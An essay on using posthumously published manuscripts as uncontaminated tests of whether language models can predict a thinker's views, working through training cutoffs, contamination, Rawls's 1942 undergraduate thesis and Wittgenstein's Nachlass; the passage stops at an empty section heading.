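# Posthumously published manuscripts as tests of whether a language model can predict a thinker's views

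## Why test a model of a thinker on papers published after death?

The notebooks, drafts, lectures, letters and student essays that a scholar leaves at death are called a Nachlass. Other scholars study these papers, some of which are published posthumously, to work out what the author believed. The papers might also be used to test language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which will readily describe how a philosopher would answer a question that the philosopher never discussed. The test requires a manuscript that the model has not learned from, and finding one is much of the difficulty. A researcher can then ask the model to predict what the manuscript contains and compare the prediction with the text.

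### What a right answer about a famous book shows

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. GPT-3, the model that *Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) used to imitate the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on hundreds of billions of words. Current models are trained on far more. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that model's training text alone came to over 10 trillion tokens. It included Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and text that OpenAI itself collected from the web between about March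 2013 and May 2026.

Language models mostly learn general patterns from their training text, but they also memorize some of it word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly, then repeated this every ten characters through the book. They counted a passage as memorized if that probability was at least one in a thousand, which requires the model to give each correct token a probability of about 87 percent on average. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, and the researchers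 got it to reproduce nearly all of the Harry Potter novel by giving it the first few words.

A model can answer questions about a famous book without having a stored copy of it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Textbooks, lecture notes and encyclopedia entries have restated his argument for half a century. A model that had learned how Rawls reasoned would name the principles correctly, but so would one that had only learned the summaries. The right answer is about equally likely in both cases, so it gives almost no reason to believe one explanation over the other.

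The practical effect of this is easier to see in fields where outcomes have dates. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four recent models to judge from the design of a cancer drug trial whether the trial had run to completion. In about 84 percent of random pairs of one completed and one stopped trial, GPT-5.5 rated the completed trial as more likely to finish. The figure fell to about 65 percent, where chance would give 50, on trials whose status became final only after the model's training data ended. GPT-5.5 therefore had some predictive skill, but a good part of its first score probably didn't come from that skill. When Fezzi removed each trial's title and registry number and asked the models to identify the trial, they returned the exact registry number for 43 to 69 percent of the trials.

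Telling a model to ignore what it learned in training does not solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues asked nine models forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Without that instruction, the models did much better on events from before their training data ended than on later ones. The instruction removed 48 percent of that advantage. Economists have found the same problem. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, cited in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), found that models often reproduce past economic figures essentially verbatim, even when told to respect a historical cutoff.

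Testing a model's predictions requires a holdout, which is material kept out of the model's training. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) state in *Large Language Models*, a paper on using such models in economics, that a score on a set of documents measures how the model does on new material if and only if the training data and the test documents do not overlap. When they do overlap, the test is contaminated. A test on a philosopher's papers can be contaminated even if the papers themselves were kept out of the training data, because a detailed review in that data can reveal what a manuscript says about as well as the manuscript can.

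### Why anyone wants the prediction

An intellectual historian might want a model of Rawls for its own sake, but the need is more pressing for people who expect AI systems to make judgments on humans' behalf. In the essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, argues that advanced systems will have to apply human concepts to unprecedented situations, and that people will want them to do so in ways people would endorse on reflection. The essay's main example is manipulation. Nobody has a very good account of where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and a system that predicts human reactions far better than any human does will face that question constantly. Often it will be unable to ask people, because the case may be too complicated to explain or the wording of the question may determine the answer.

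A system in that position acts on a claim about what people would conclude if they thought the matter through. We should check whether such claims tend to be true, but ethics offers very little to check them against. Forecasters can wait to see what happens or grade similar forecasts from the past, but as Carlsmith points out, philosophers never get such feedback. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* describes one way around this, which is to find the process that does best on questions with verifiable answers and then use it on the unverifiable ones. We can verify what a philosopher wrote in a particular notebook, and predicting this is much closer to philosophy than predicting the result of a cancer trial. Getting from what the philosopher wrote to what they would have concluded on reflection still requires a separate argument.

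Asking a living thinker is a more direct way to check a model's predictions than comparing them with posthumous papers. *Large Language Model of a Philosopher* reports that experts on Dennett's work often mistook paragraphs by a GPT-3 imitation for his own. A paragraph can sound like Dennett and still get his view wrong, but he was alive in 2023 and could have said so. Nobody can ask Rawls, who died in 2002, a new question.

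The papers a thinker leaves at death, known as a Nachlass, look like the next best test material because they contain answers in the thinker's own words, often a great many of them. Leibniz left more than 200,000 pages, most of which remain unpublished, and Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, left about 40,000. A Nachlass can also contain ideas that the published books don't. The test needs these because a model that only repeats the books will score well on papers that repeat them too. Mathematicians learned from Carl Friedrich Gauss's papers, for example, that he had gone quite a way toward discovering non-Euclidean geometry. The supply of papers varies between thinkers, though. Alfred North Whitehead and Henri Bergson both asked for theirs to be destroyed, and their widows complied.

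The model may have learned from pages that the thinker never published, because other people may have published them long before anyone trained the model.

### The four dates

Whether a manuscript can work as a holdout depends on four dates: when the author wrote it, when it surfaced, when commentary on it began, and the tested model's training cutoff.

The training cutoff is the date after which no text is supposed to have entered a model's training data, but the knowledge cutoff a company publishes can be earlier than the last data it used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the product page for that model, gives a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026, while the company's summary of the training content allows for data collected as late as August 6. A philosopher's letter first published in June 2026 could therefore be in the training data despite appearing after the knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's documents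 show a similar gap for Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison table in *Claude Fable 5.1* gives Haiku 4.5 a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable, of February 2025, but *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* states that its training used data up to July 2025. Anyone choosing a test text should go by the later date.

The surfacing date is when the text, or any public description of it, first became available to readers. It can be much earlier than the date on the printed edition's title page, because a biographer may have paraphrased the manuscript or a visiting scholar may have quoted two paragraphs of it in an article. Fezzi found the same problem in the medical data. Researchers commonly guard against recall by sorting trials by when their results were posted, but an outcome can become knowable well before that, and the models could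 name many of the trials even in the most recently posted group.

Commentary starts when the text surfaces or some time afterwards, and it needs its own date because it spreads more widely than the text. An expensive scholarly edition may never reach a training set. OpenAI's crawler, for example, is not designed to get around paywalls. Reviews of the edition, the publisher's summary and a graduate student's blog post are usually free to read online.

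A text is clean for a given model if it surfaced after the model's training cutoff. If it surfaced earlier but hardly anyone had discussed it by the cutoff, its status is doubtful and someone has to investigate. If commentary had built up before the cutoff, it is sensible to assume contamination, whether or not the text itself was in the training data.

The rule depends on four dates, and the date of the author's death is not one of them. An article that a living philosopher publishes next week, having shown it to nobody, is as clean a test of today's models as a newly discovered notebook. The author's death matters only because we can no longer ask the author what they think.

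The rule also mentions "a given model" because whether a text is contaminated depends on the model being tested. Li and colleagues tested two models on forecasting questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024. This was after GPT-5.1's training cutoff (September 2024) but before DeepSeek-V3.2's (around the turn of the year), so the questions were a fair test only of GPT-5.1. Forecasts were scored by squared error, where lower is better, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 against 0.204 for GPT-5.1. On questions that neither model's training data could have answered, GPT-5.1 did better, with 0.21 against 0.23.

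Three cases show how the dates combine for manuscripts.

| Text | Written | Surfaced | Commentary began | Model's cutoff | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2009 | Decades earlier | 2009 at the latest | 2009 at the latest | 2025 | Contaminated |
| First published in 1950 | 1900 | 1950, if nobody described it sooner | 1950 or later | 1930 | Clean, if the data really stop at 1930 |
| Found in October 2026 | Any date | October 2026 | Barely begun | June 2026 | Clean for this model, doubtful at best for its successors |

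Rawls's undergraduate thesis belongs in the first row. It was published in 2009, seven years after his death, but a model whose training data run to 2025 could still have been trained on it. Wittgenstein's manuscripts, which the University of Bergen has published in digital form, raise the same worry on a much larger scale.

The second row needs a vintage model, one trained only on text from before a chosen historical date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built one because a modern model that seems to predict later events may have memorized them. A manuscript that has been in every university library since 1950 can still be new to a vintage model, but only if the training data contains nothing from after the cutoff. Luo and colleagues report that an earlier vintage model, with a stated cutoff of 1930, correctly identified the US president in 1936. This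 doesn't show that the model was trained on text from 1950, but it does show that some later material got into the training data, and there is no obvious reason why all of that material should date from before 1950.

The third row is the most straightforward but the least durable. Anthropic lists June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2, so a notebook discovered that October would be new to it. The announcement, the first newspaper extracts and the first scholarly reactions could then be included in the next model's training data. An older model such as Claude Opus 3, with data up to August 2023, can be tested on over three years of newly surfaced papers, but it is also much weaker, so we could infer little from a poor score about what current models can do.

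### An unseen text and a representative one

Even if a manuscript was not in the model's training data, it may not represent what its author thought. Philosophers sometimes write to pass a course, to try out an opponent's position, or to test an idea. A person's considered view is what that person would endorse after full reflection, and an unpublished manuscript may differ from it. The date of writing, which hardly matters for contamination, matters a lot here, because an essay written at twenty-one and a draft written at sixty are different kinds of evidence about the mature philosopher's views. Editors can also shape the text. Nietzsche's sister and a friend compiled *The Will to Power* from notes he had left, so even a perfect prediction of that book would partly be a prediction of their editorial choices.

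Thinkers have disagreed about what their unpublished papers were worth. Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, told an adopted son in 1925 to look after his handwritten material, saying, "Even if all is not gold, there is gold in it." The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle tried to destroy everything he had not chosen to publish. A test on Frege's papers would give a model equal credit for predicting the valuable parts and the rest, while a test on Ryle's would have to use the one or two papers that survived, which he had meant nobody to read.

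Contamination inflates the score, so a good result on a text the model may have seen proves little, although a bad result still counts against the model. An unrepresentative text can mislead in either direction. The model may describe the thinker's considered view correctly and be marked wrong because the text records a passing thought, or it may match the text and get credit for predicting a view the thinker soon dropped. *A Theory of Justice* represents Rawls's thought at the time about as well as any text could, but it is useless as a holdout for any current model. A fragment that surfaced last month may be unseen but unrepresentative. Comparing dates can settle whether a text is unseen, but judging whether it is representative requires finding out why the thinker wrote it and why it stayed unpublished.

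## What does Rawls's undergraduate thesis test?

John Rawls spent his career working out principles of justice that citizens could accept whatever their religion. At twenty-one he wrote a thesis on sin and salvation whose first assumption is that the Christian God exists. Few people who knew only his books would have predicted it. This makes it an attractive test, because a model that understands how Rawls thought should do better than those readers. But today's models may well have been trained on the thesis, and the scholars who would write the answer key disagree about how it relates to his later work.

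### How the thesis came to light

Rawls submitted "A Brief Inquiry into the Meaning of Sin and Faith" to Princeton's philosophy department in December 1942, shortly before he went to war. Gregory (2007) reports in *Before the Original Position* that it ran to 169 pages of text and that its two readers gave it 98 out of 100. One copy went to the Princeton library. Rawls kept the other, with the readers' comments in its margins, and it ended up in his archive at Harvard, where nobody paid it any attention.

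Not long after Rawls died in 2002, Eric Gregory, a professor of religion at Princeton, found the thesis while browsing the library catalogue for senior theses by famous graduates. He gave talks about it in 2006, published the first analysis in 2007, and suggested to Rawls's widow, Margaret, that it should become a book. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Thomas Nagel write in their *Introduction* (2009) to that book that everyone agreed Rawls would have refused. He had written the thesis under time pressure, for two readers, and had long since abandoned its views. They report that his literary executors gave this presumed refusal less weight than they would have given an actual one. Harvard University Press published the thesis in 2009.

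The same volume contains "On My Religion", a short essay that Rawls never circulated and that turned up in his files after his death. Weithman (2009) reports in the review *A Brief Inquiry into the Meaning of Sin & Faith* that the essay is dated 1997, although Margaret Rawls told Gregory that her husband wrote it in the late 1980s or early 1990s.

### What Rawls argued in 1942

Rawls's main target is what he calls naturalism, the mistake of treating every relation as a natural relation. In a natural relation, a person wants or avoids some object, such as a cup of coffee, and Rawls sees nothing wrong with that. But he thinks our relations with other people and with God are personal, meaning that each responds to the other as a person. He accuses Plato and Aristotle of naturalism when they describe ethics as the pursuit of the good, and Augustine and Aquinas of bringing it into Christianity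 by treating God as the most desirable of all objects. In *The Theological Ethics of the Young Rawls and Its Background*, a long commentary written for the 2009 volume, the philosopher Robert Adams calls this reading of Augustine "neither persuasive nor fair".

Rawls argues that human beings exist for community. He describes sin as the "destruction and repudiation of community" and faith as the restoration of community. The sinner's punishment is to be alone. Rawls thinks sin begins with egotism, the wish to be superior to other people, rather than with bodily appetites. He took the term from the British philosopher Philip Leon, who distinguished egotism from egoism, the pursuit of things for oneself. Rawls's example of an egotist is a capitalist who walks around his estate congratulating himself, and who is greedy because he is proud. Rawls thinks groups can be egotists too, and gives examples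 of groups that take pride in keeping others out, from college clubs to the Nazis.

Rawls's attack on merit follows from this. Pelagianism, named after a monk who taught around the year 400, is the view that people can earn salvation by freely choosing to be good. Rawls sides with Augustine against it: "There is no merit before God." Adams finds two reasons for this in the thesis. The first is that everything a person has is a gift. Rawls imagines an upright man who is forced to ask who paid for his education, taught him his manners and raised him in a good family. The second is that people who take credit for their good deeds are claiming to be better than others, which is also egotism.

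Rawls also rejects the social contract, the idea that society rests on an agreement among its members. He takes Hobbes and Locke to be describing a bargain between self-interested individuals, and he thinks a society built on mutual egoism is "heading for certain destruction". He also objects that nobody is fully a person outside a community, so the individuals who supposedly make the contract could not exist before the society it creates.

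Much of this came from the Protestant theology of the time. Gregory classes the thesis as neo-orthodox, after a movement that arose around the First World War and opposed both liberal theology and biblical literalism. Its theologians held that people know God because God reveals himself, and they put little trust in philosophical proofs. Rawls wrote that he had learned most from one of them, the Swiss theologian Emil Brunner, who had taught at Princeton Theological Seminary in 1938–39. Adams was unsure about the label. He thinks the thesis belongs to the neo-orthodox climate, but that Rawls showed little interest in the movement's battles and had no developed doctrine of Christ. MacKenzie Bok (2015), in *To the Mountaintop Again*, disagrees with Gregory and calls the thesis's central convictions liberal Protestant.

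### Eight questions for a model

We could ask the questions below of a model that had read everything Rawls published in his lifetime but nothing about the thesis. The answers rely mostly on Gregory, Weithman's review, and Cohen and Nagel's *John Rawls* (2009), a *Times Literary Supplement* essay they drew from their introduction.

| | Question | What the published work suggests | What the thesis says | Relation |
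|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Should people receive benefits according to merit? | No. Even the willingness to make an effort depends on family and circumstances. | No. Merit is "a concept rooted in sin". | Continuity |
| 2 | Is ethics the pursuit of the highest good? | No. The right is prior to the good. | No. Ethics concerns relations between persons. | Continuity |
| 3 | Should the individual dissolve into the community? | No. Persons are separate, and gains to some do not cancel losses to others. | No. Salvation keeps each person distinct. | Continuity |
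| 4 | Why do people want excessive wealth and power? | They are insecure about their status. | They want to be superior to others. | Continuity |
| 5 | Is the social contract a sound idea? | Yes, if the parties do not know their own place in society. | No. All contract theories are false. | Reversal |
| 6 | Can we work out how to live together without appealing to God? | Yes. People of any faith or none can accept the same principles. | No. Religion and ethics are inseparable. | Reversal |
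| 7 | What is the chief problem of politics? | Finding fair terms for people who reasonably disagree. | Harnessing human sin. | Reversal |
| 8 | Which comes first, good institutions or good people? | Institutions. People who live under just ones acquire a sense of justice. | People. Bad institutions are "a sure sign of sinful men". | Reversal |

The obvious comparison for a model is the persistence baseline, which predicts that an unseen text expresses the same views as the author's known works. The name comes from weather forecasting, where a persistence forecast predicts that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. Here the baseline gets the first four questions right and the last four wrong. A model that got only the same four right would have shown only that it had learned the views in Rawls's books. A model that scored seven out of eight would have predicted at least three places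 where the young Rawls disagreed with the older one, which would be much more impressive.

The baseline's score depends heavily on who picks the questions. Cohen and Nagel list five main points of contact between the thesis and the later work. Three correspond to the first three questions in the table, and the other two are a rejection of society as a bargain among egoists and a condemnation of inequality based on exclusion and hierarchy. If an examiner turned those five points into questions, the baseline would score five out of five and no model could beat it. A test made only of reversals would be no better, because a model could pass by contradicting Rawls's published views. On the eight questions above, that strategy scores four, the same as the persistence baseline.

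Another baseline to consider is how well a model could do without using anything it knows about Rawls. The examiner has to tell the model something about the text, and the thesis has "sin", "faith" and "community" in its full title. From the title and date, the model can guess that the author was a believer, which makes question 6 very easy. It might then answer most of the others from a general knowledge of theology. Salvation by grace instead of merit had been central to Protestant theology since Luther. The Swedish theologian Anders Nygren, whom Rawls cites, had already accused Augustine of borrowing the pursuit of the highest good from Plato. Brunner held that people become themselves only in relation to others, but he also attacked collectivism. The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought government existed to restrain sin. A forecaster who had read Nygren, Brunner and Niebuhr but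 never heard of Rawls might well get six of the eight questions right, two more than the persistence baseline.

This forecaster would probably miss questions 4 and 8. On question 4, Niebuhr traced sin to anxiety about being finite, arguing that people grasp at wealth and power because they cannot accept their limits. Rawls replied that anxiety is a result of sin and that the root of sin is the desire for superiority. On question 8, Adams thinks Niebuhr would have criticized the thesis for expecting too much from individual conversion and too little from reforming institutions.

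Question 4 is especially useful because a careful reader of the published work could get it right. Weithman had wondered why the later Rawls assumed, without much argument, that excessive desires for wealth and position come from anxiety about status. After reading the thesis, he concluded that Rawls had held a version of this view since 1942 and had never gone back to examine it. Both baselines fail on question 8, so a correct answer to it would count for more than a correct answer to any other question.

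### Disagreements about the answer key

Rawls's view of the social contract looks like the clearest reversal in the table, and Gregory treats it as one, finding the young Rawls "thoroughly opposed" to the tradition that the older Rawls revived. Gregory also notes that the thesis anticipates later critics such as Michael Sandel, who complained that Rawls's theory ignored how communities form people. The New York Review of Books (2010) called this one of the ironies in the reception of Rawls's work, because Rawls had sketched the argument himself three decades before *A Theory of Justice*.

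Cohen and Nagel count the same passages as evidence of continuity. They argue that the mature Rawls did not think society was a bargain either. He used the imaginary contract of *A Theory of Justice* to represent what it means to treat people fairly. He also retained the young Rawls's point that society forms persons, and it became one of his reasons for keeping the parties to the contract ignorant of their own place in society. If Cohen and Nagel are right, the persistence baseline scores five out of eight.

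The two sides agree about what the thesis says. They disagree about how the published Rawls would answer a vague question, and splitting that question in two would resolve the disagreement. The young Rawls and the published Rawls would both answer no to "Does society rest on a bargain between self-interested people?" The published Rawls would answer yes to "Can an imagined agreement under fair conditions identify principles of justice?", but the young Rawls never considered this second question, so the examiner would have to leave it out.

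The table also oversimplifies merit. According to Adams, *A Theory of Justice* keeps a secular form of the thesis's argument that our advantages are unearned, and calls their distribution a natural lottery. The thesis's other argument, that an interest in merit is a form of egotism, does not appear there. A model working from Rawls's books could therefore predict the conclusion but miss one of the two reasons for it. It would still get full marks on a yes-or-no question, so the examiner should also ask for the reasons.

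Scholars disagree about how much the thesis reveals about Rawls's later work. *On John Rawls's A Brief Inquiry* (Weithman 2012) surveys the positions. William Galston and Peter Berkowitz think some central arguments of *A Theory of Justice* need religious premises that Rawls stated openly in 1942 and later kept without saying so. Gilbert Meilaender and David Schaefer think students of the mature Rawls have little to gain from the thesis.

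Weithman rejects both views. He thinks Rawls kept asking how people could live together in a way that expresses their social nature, but changed his answer. In 1942 Rawls supposed that people who had truly converted would simply know what they owed each other. By 1971 he had decided that even saints could have irreconcilable ideals, so a society of converts would still need principles of justice. On this account, the answer to question 7 changed because Rawls went on thinking about the same problem.

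Hilary Bok, who taught moral and political theory at Johns Hopkins, reads the development in much the same way. In *When Rawls Met Jesus*, she describes the later work as an attempt to say what a society would be like if its citizens' relations were personal instead of natural. She points out that utilitarianism, the main theory that *A Theory of Justice* argues against, derives morality from desires and pleasures, which makes it a form of naturalism in the young Rawls's sense. MacKenzie Bok agrees that the convictions survived but argues that Rawls found a new basis for them after the war by applying Wittgenstein's later arguments about concepts and criteria to ethics. Gališanka's *John Rawls* (2019) also begins the story of Rawls's theory with a chapter called "Protestant Beginnings". Scholars differ on how much weight to give those beginnings. In a note on the literature, MacKenzie Bok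 contrasts an earlier article by Gališanka and Mark Bevir with Cohen and Nagel's reading.

I would trust an answer key only where Gregory, Cohen and Nagel, Adams and Weithman would all sign it.

### A test that runs backwards in time

Rawls wrote the thesis before anything he published, so the model has to infer his earlier thinking from his later work. Where he reversed his views, the model has to predict what he gave up, and his books contain little evidence of this because he kept his own religious history out of them.

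In "On My Religion", Rawls recalls that he was an orthodox Episcopalian when he joined the army and had abandoned those beliefs by June 1945. The New York Review describes three wartime events that he connected with the change. A Lutheran chaplain preached that God was aiming American bullets at the Japanese while protecting Americans from Japanese fire. A friend who shared his tent died on a mission that Rawls might easily have been sent on instead. Then he learned of the Holocaust, and could not see how to pray for help to a God who had not saved millions of Jews from Hitler.

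Nobody could deduce these events from *A Theory of Justice*, so a model that missed question 6 might still predict the mature Rawls's views well and lack only a piece of his biography. But some of that biography was available. According to The New Republic's *On Rawls*, people had known for some time that Rawls immersed himself in theology at Princeton and considered the priesthood.

The late essay, "On My Religion", is also an unreliable guide to the thesis. Weithman doubts that the young Rawls was as orthodox as he later remembered. In the thesis, salvation does not seem to depend on a creed, the sacraments or obedience to a church, and its views could be true even if at least half the articles in the catechism Rawls grew up with were false. Adams and Weithman both note that Rawls already rejects harsh doctrines of predestination in the thesis, though he later held them against Christianity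 as a whole. In the essay he complains that Christianity makes people preoccupied with their own salvation, but he rejects that preoccupation in the thesis too. A model given only the essay could easily get these points wrong.

"On My Religion" could itself serve as a test, in the more usual direction of predicting a later text from earlier books. But it is short, and much of it concerns matters the books don't discuss, so the persistence baseline would often give no prediction.

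### Which models could have taken the test

The table shows what a reader could have found at each date, and what this means for a model whose training data stop there.

| End of | What was public | Status of the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | The Princeton copy and its catalogue entry; Rawls's early interest in the priesthood | Clean, apart from the title |
| 2006 | Gregory's talks | Doubtful |
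| 2007 | Gregory's article, with extensive quotations from the thesis and some from "On My Religion" | Contaminated |
| 2009 | Both full texts, the essays by Cohen and Nagel and by Adams, and the first reviews | Contaminated |
| 2026 | All of this, plus more than a decade of further scholarship | Contaminated |

Strictly speaking, the thesis surfaced when the Princeton library first let readers consult it, decades before 2002. This probably doesn't undermine the test, since Gregory knew of no earlier analysis and a model cannot learn from a typescript that nobody has copied or described. A model could, however, have learned the title from the catalogue entry.

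The thesis could therefore have served as a holdout for a model with a training cutoff before 2006. But a cutoff of 1930, when Rawls was nine, would be too early, because the model would have none of his writing to predict from. The training data needs to include *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and for questions 6 and 7 it should also include *Political Liberalism* (1993), which explains how people with different religions could share political principles. The best cutoff would fall between Rawls's last books, around 2001, and the end of 2005.

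No company was training models that could discuss Rawls in those years. GPT-3 came out in 2020, and its successors were trained on even later text. Current commercial models are therefore no use for this test, though someone could build a vintage model with a suitable cutoff today. Cohen and Nagel's newspaper essay alone contains the answers to at least six of the eight questions, and a Portuguese-language blog reposted it in April 2009.

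## How much of Wittgenstein's Nachlass is really unseen?

Rawls's thesis is one essay, and we know roughly when readers learned its contents, but the papers of the Austrian-British philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) were published in pieces over almost seventy years. He also rewrote his remarks so often that a newly published page may contain material readers have known for decades. Knowing that a page was not in a model's training data is therefore of little use unless we also know that no other version of it was.

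Wittgenstein published only one philosophical book in his lifetime, the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), in which he argued that a meaningful sentence is a picture of a possible fact. He gave up philosophy for most of the 1920s, returned to Cambridge in 1929, and worked until his death on a second book, in which he criticized much of the first. It became *Philosophical Investigations*, which is about how people use words in everyday activities such as shopping and building. Nearly all of his later philosophy reached the public through his Nachlass.

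### Twenty thousand pages

The Wittgenstein Archives at the University of Bergen, in *Wittgenstein's Nachlass*, puts the collection at some 20,000 pages, written between 1913 and 1951, mostly in German. Wittgenstein wrote in short, separate remarks, from a line to several pages long. Gomułka, in *Wittgenstein Ontology*, counts nearly 55,000 of them in 161 documents.

Scholars cite the documents by the numbers that the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave them in his 1969 catalogue. Manuscripts start at 101, typescripts at 201, and dictations at 301. The Bergen archive has extended the system to individual remarks. For example, Ms-101,1r[1] is the first block of text on the first page of the first notebook. In it, Wittgenstein records on 9 August 1914 that the army had accepted him two days before.

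The manuscripts are pocket notebooks, loose sheets and two series of bound volumes. Wittgenstein numbered the first series I to XVIII and filled it between 1929 and 1940. He dictated most of the typescripts from these volumes. His best-known dictations are the Blue Book and the Brown Book, given in English to his Cambridge students between 1933 and 1935.

### How the papers came out

Wittgenstein left his papers to von Wright and two other friends, Rush Rhees and Elizabeth Anscombe, and asked them to publish what they thought fit. The table lists the main editions. Most of its dates come from Erbacher's *Editorial Approaches to Wittgenstein's Nachlass* (2015), which draws on the executors' letters.

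| Published | Edition | When Wittgenstein wrote the contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | *Philosophical Investigations* | 1944–46 (Part I, final typescript), 1949 (Part II) |
| 1956 | *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* | 1937–44 |
| 1958 | *The Blue and Brown Books* | 1933–35 |
| 1961 | *Notebooks 1914–1916* | First World War |
| 1964 | *Philosophical Remarks* (German text) | 1929–30 |
| 1967 | *Zettel* | Mostly 1945–48 |
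| 1967–68 | Cornell microfilm | Almost everything then known |
| 1969 | *On Certainty*; *Philosophical Grammar* (German text) | Last 18 months of his life; mostly early 1930s |
| 1980 | *Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology* | 1947–48 |
| 1982, 1992 | *Last Writings on the Philosophy of Psychology* | 1948–51 |
| 1994–2000 | Vienna Edition | 1929–33 |
| 2000 | Bergen Electronic Edition, on CD-ROM | Nearly the whole Nachlass |
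| 2016 | Bergen's transcriptions, free online | Nearly the whole Nachlass |
| 2020 | Dictations to Francis Skinner | Mostly 1933–35 |

In the conference paper *Wittgenstein's Nachlass. The Bergen Electronic Edition*, Hespe, of the University of Bergen, estimated that editors had by then published less than half of the Nachlass's pages. But libraries could buy the Cornell microfilm from the late 1960s, and many did. Kenny (2006), who became one of the trustees of the papers, recalls in *A brief history of Wittgenstein editing* that the photography was poor and the collection incomplete. Scholars could still read and quote the microfilm, so an "unpublished" page may have been available thirty years before its first edition.

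Some documents turned up late. Trinity College, Cambridge, which holds most of the originals, records that one of the executors received a box of manuscripts in December 1951 and that more came to light in 1952 and 1965. The earliest version of the *Investigations* did not reappear until 1993.

Wittgenstein wrote many of his private thoughts in a simple code, including in the notebooks he kept as a soldier. Anscombe and von Wright cut the coded passages from the 1961 edition out of loyalty to him, and the passages were covered up on the official microfilm. But the executors had also made an uncensored copy, and in 1985 a pirate edition of the wartime passages appeared under the title *Geheime Tagebücher* ("Secret Diaries"). The Bergen site now offers the coded passages from 1914 to 1950 as a single collection. Because readers have been curious about them for forty years, these passages are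 probably among the parts of the Nachlass most likely to be in a current model's training data.

All the transcriptions made by the Wittgenstein Archives at the University of Bergen have been free to read online since 27 May 2016, according to the archive's *Open Access to transcriptions of the Wittgenstein Nachlass* (2016). This doesn't prove that any company trained a model on them. One of the two sites that host them produces a text only after the reader chooses a document from a menu, so a web crawler might miss it. Most of the transcriptions also remain under ordinary copyright. But the other site, Wittgenstein Source, has fixed pages that a crawler could collect more easily, and the archive offers about 5,000 pages for download under a licence that permits non-commercial reuse (*WAB XML transcriptions of Wittgenstein’s Nachlass*, 2025). Unless a developer lets outsiders search its training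 data, it is safest to assume that a current model was trained on a good part of the Nachlass.

### One remark, many versions

Even if a company could show that it had excluded the Bergen sites from a model's training data, the data would still include the printed books. Because of how Wittgenstein worked, those books contain much of what is in the manuscripts.

Wittgenstein often began with a remark in a pocket notebook, copied it with changes into a large volume, and then chose remarks from the volumes to dictate to a typist. He cut up the typescript or its carbon copy, rearranged the pieces, and sometimes had the result typed again. He then wrote corrections on the new typescript and started copying parts of it out by hand. In *Text-Genetic-Philosophical Notes About the Wittgenstein Nachlass*, Schulte, who has edited several of the texts, estimates that between 1929 and 1932 Wittgenstein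 filled about 3,000 manuscript pages and dictated almost 1,100 pages from them.

The result is many near-duplicates, passages that repeat others with small changes. One example is the opening of the *Investigations*, where Wittgenstein quotes Augustine's account of learning to speak as a child by watching adults name things, and objects that it describes only part of language. Pichler's *Wittgensteins Philosophische Untersuchungen* (1997) traces the book's first four sections through about a dozen documents, and the table shows seven of them. The right-hand column comes mainly from *A sortable table of Wittgenstein's works and Nachlass*, also by Pichler, who directs the Bergen archive's editions. It lists where editors have published each document.

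| Written | Document | First edition to include it |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | Ms-111, a manuscript volume | Vienna Edition, mid-1990s |
| 1932 | Ts-212, cuttings from earlier typescripts | Bergen Electronic Edition, 2000 |
| 1932–33 | Ts-213, the "Big Typescript" | In part in *Philosophical Grammar*, 1969; complete in 2000 |
| 1933 | Ms-114, a handwritten revision of the Big Typescript | *Philosophical Grammar*, 1969 |
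| 1934 | Ts-310, the Brown Book | *The Blue and Brown Books*, 1958 |
| 1936–37 | Ms-142, the first version of the *Investigations* | Bergen Electronic Edition, 2000 |
| 1944–46 | Ts-227, the final version | *Philosophical Investigations*, 1953 |

The final version of Wittgenstein's discussion of Augustine was published before his earlier drafts. When the Vienna Edition first printed the Ms-111 draft in the 1990s, the discussion had already been famous for forty years from the *Investigations*. A model could predict the draft's main point by recalling that book, and the persistence baseline would do about as well for the same reason.

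Nobody has published an exact figure for how much of the Nachlass is repetition, but Kenny's account contains a rough one. In 1990 the trustees met the publisher Blackwell to discuss a complete printed edition, which they estimated would take about 30 substantial volumes, or about 15 if the editors were more selective and left out the overlaps. On that estimate, around half the pages might be useless in a test even if the model had never seen them.

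A researcher could try to remove the near-duplicates and test the model on the rest, but this would change what the test measures. Schulte notes that in the first four manuscript volumes, Wittgenstein marked some remarks with a slash and others with an asterisk. Practically all the remarks with a slash went into the next typescript, and hardly any of those with an asterisk did. The remaining material therefore includes many remarks that Wittgenstein considered and decided not to use. He may have rejected some and simply had no place for others, but either way they are weaker evidence of his considered view than the remarks he copied out five times.

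### The dictations to Skinner

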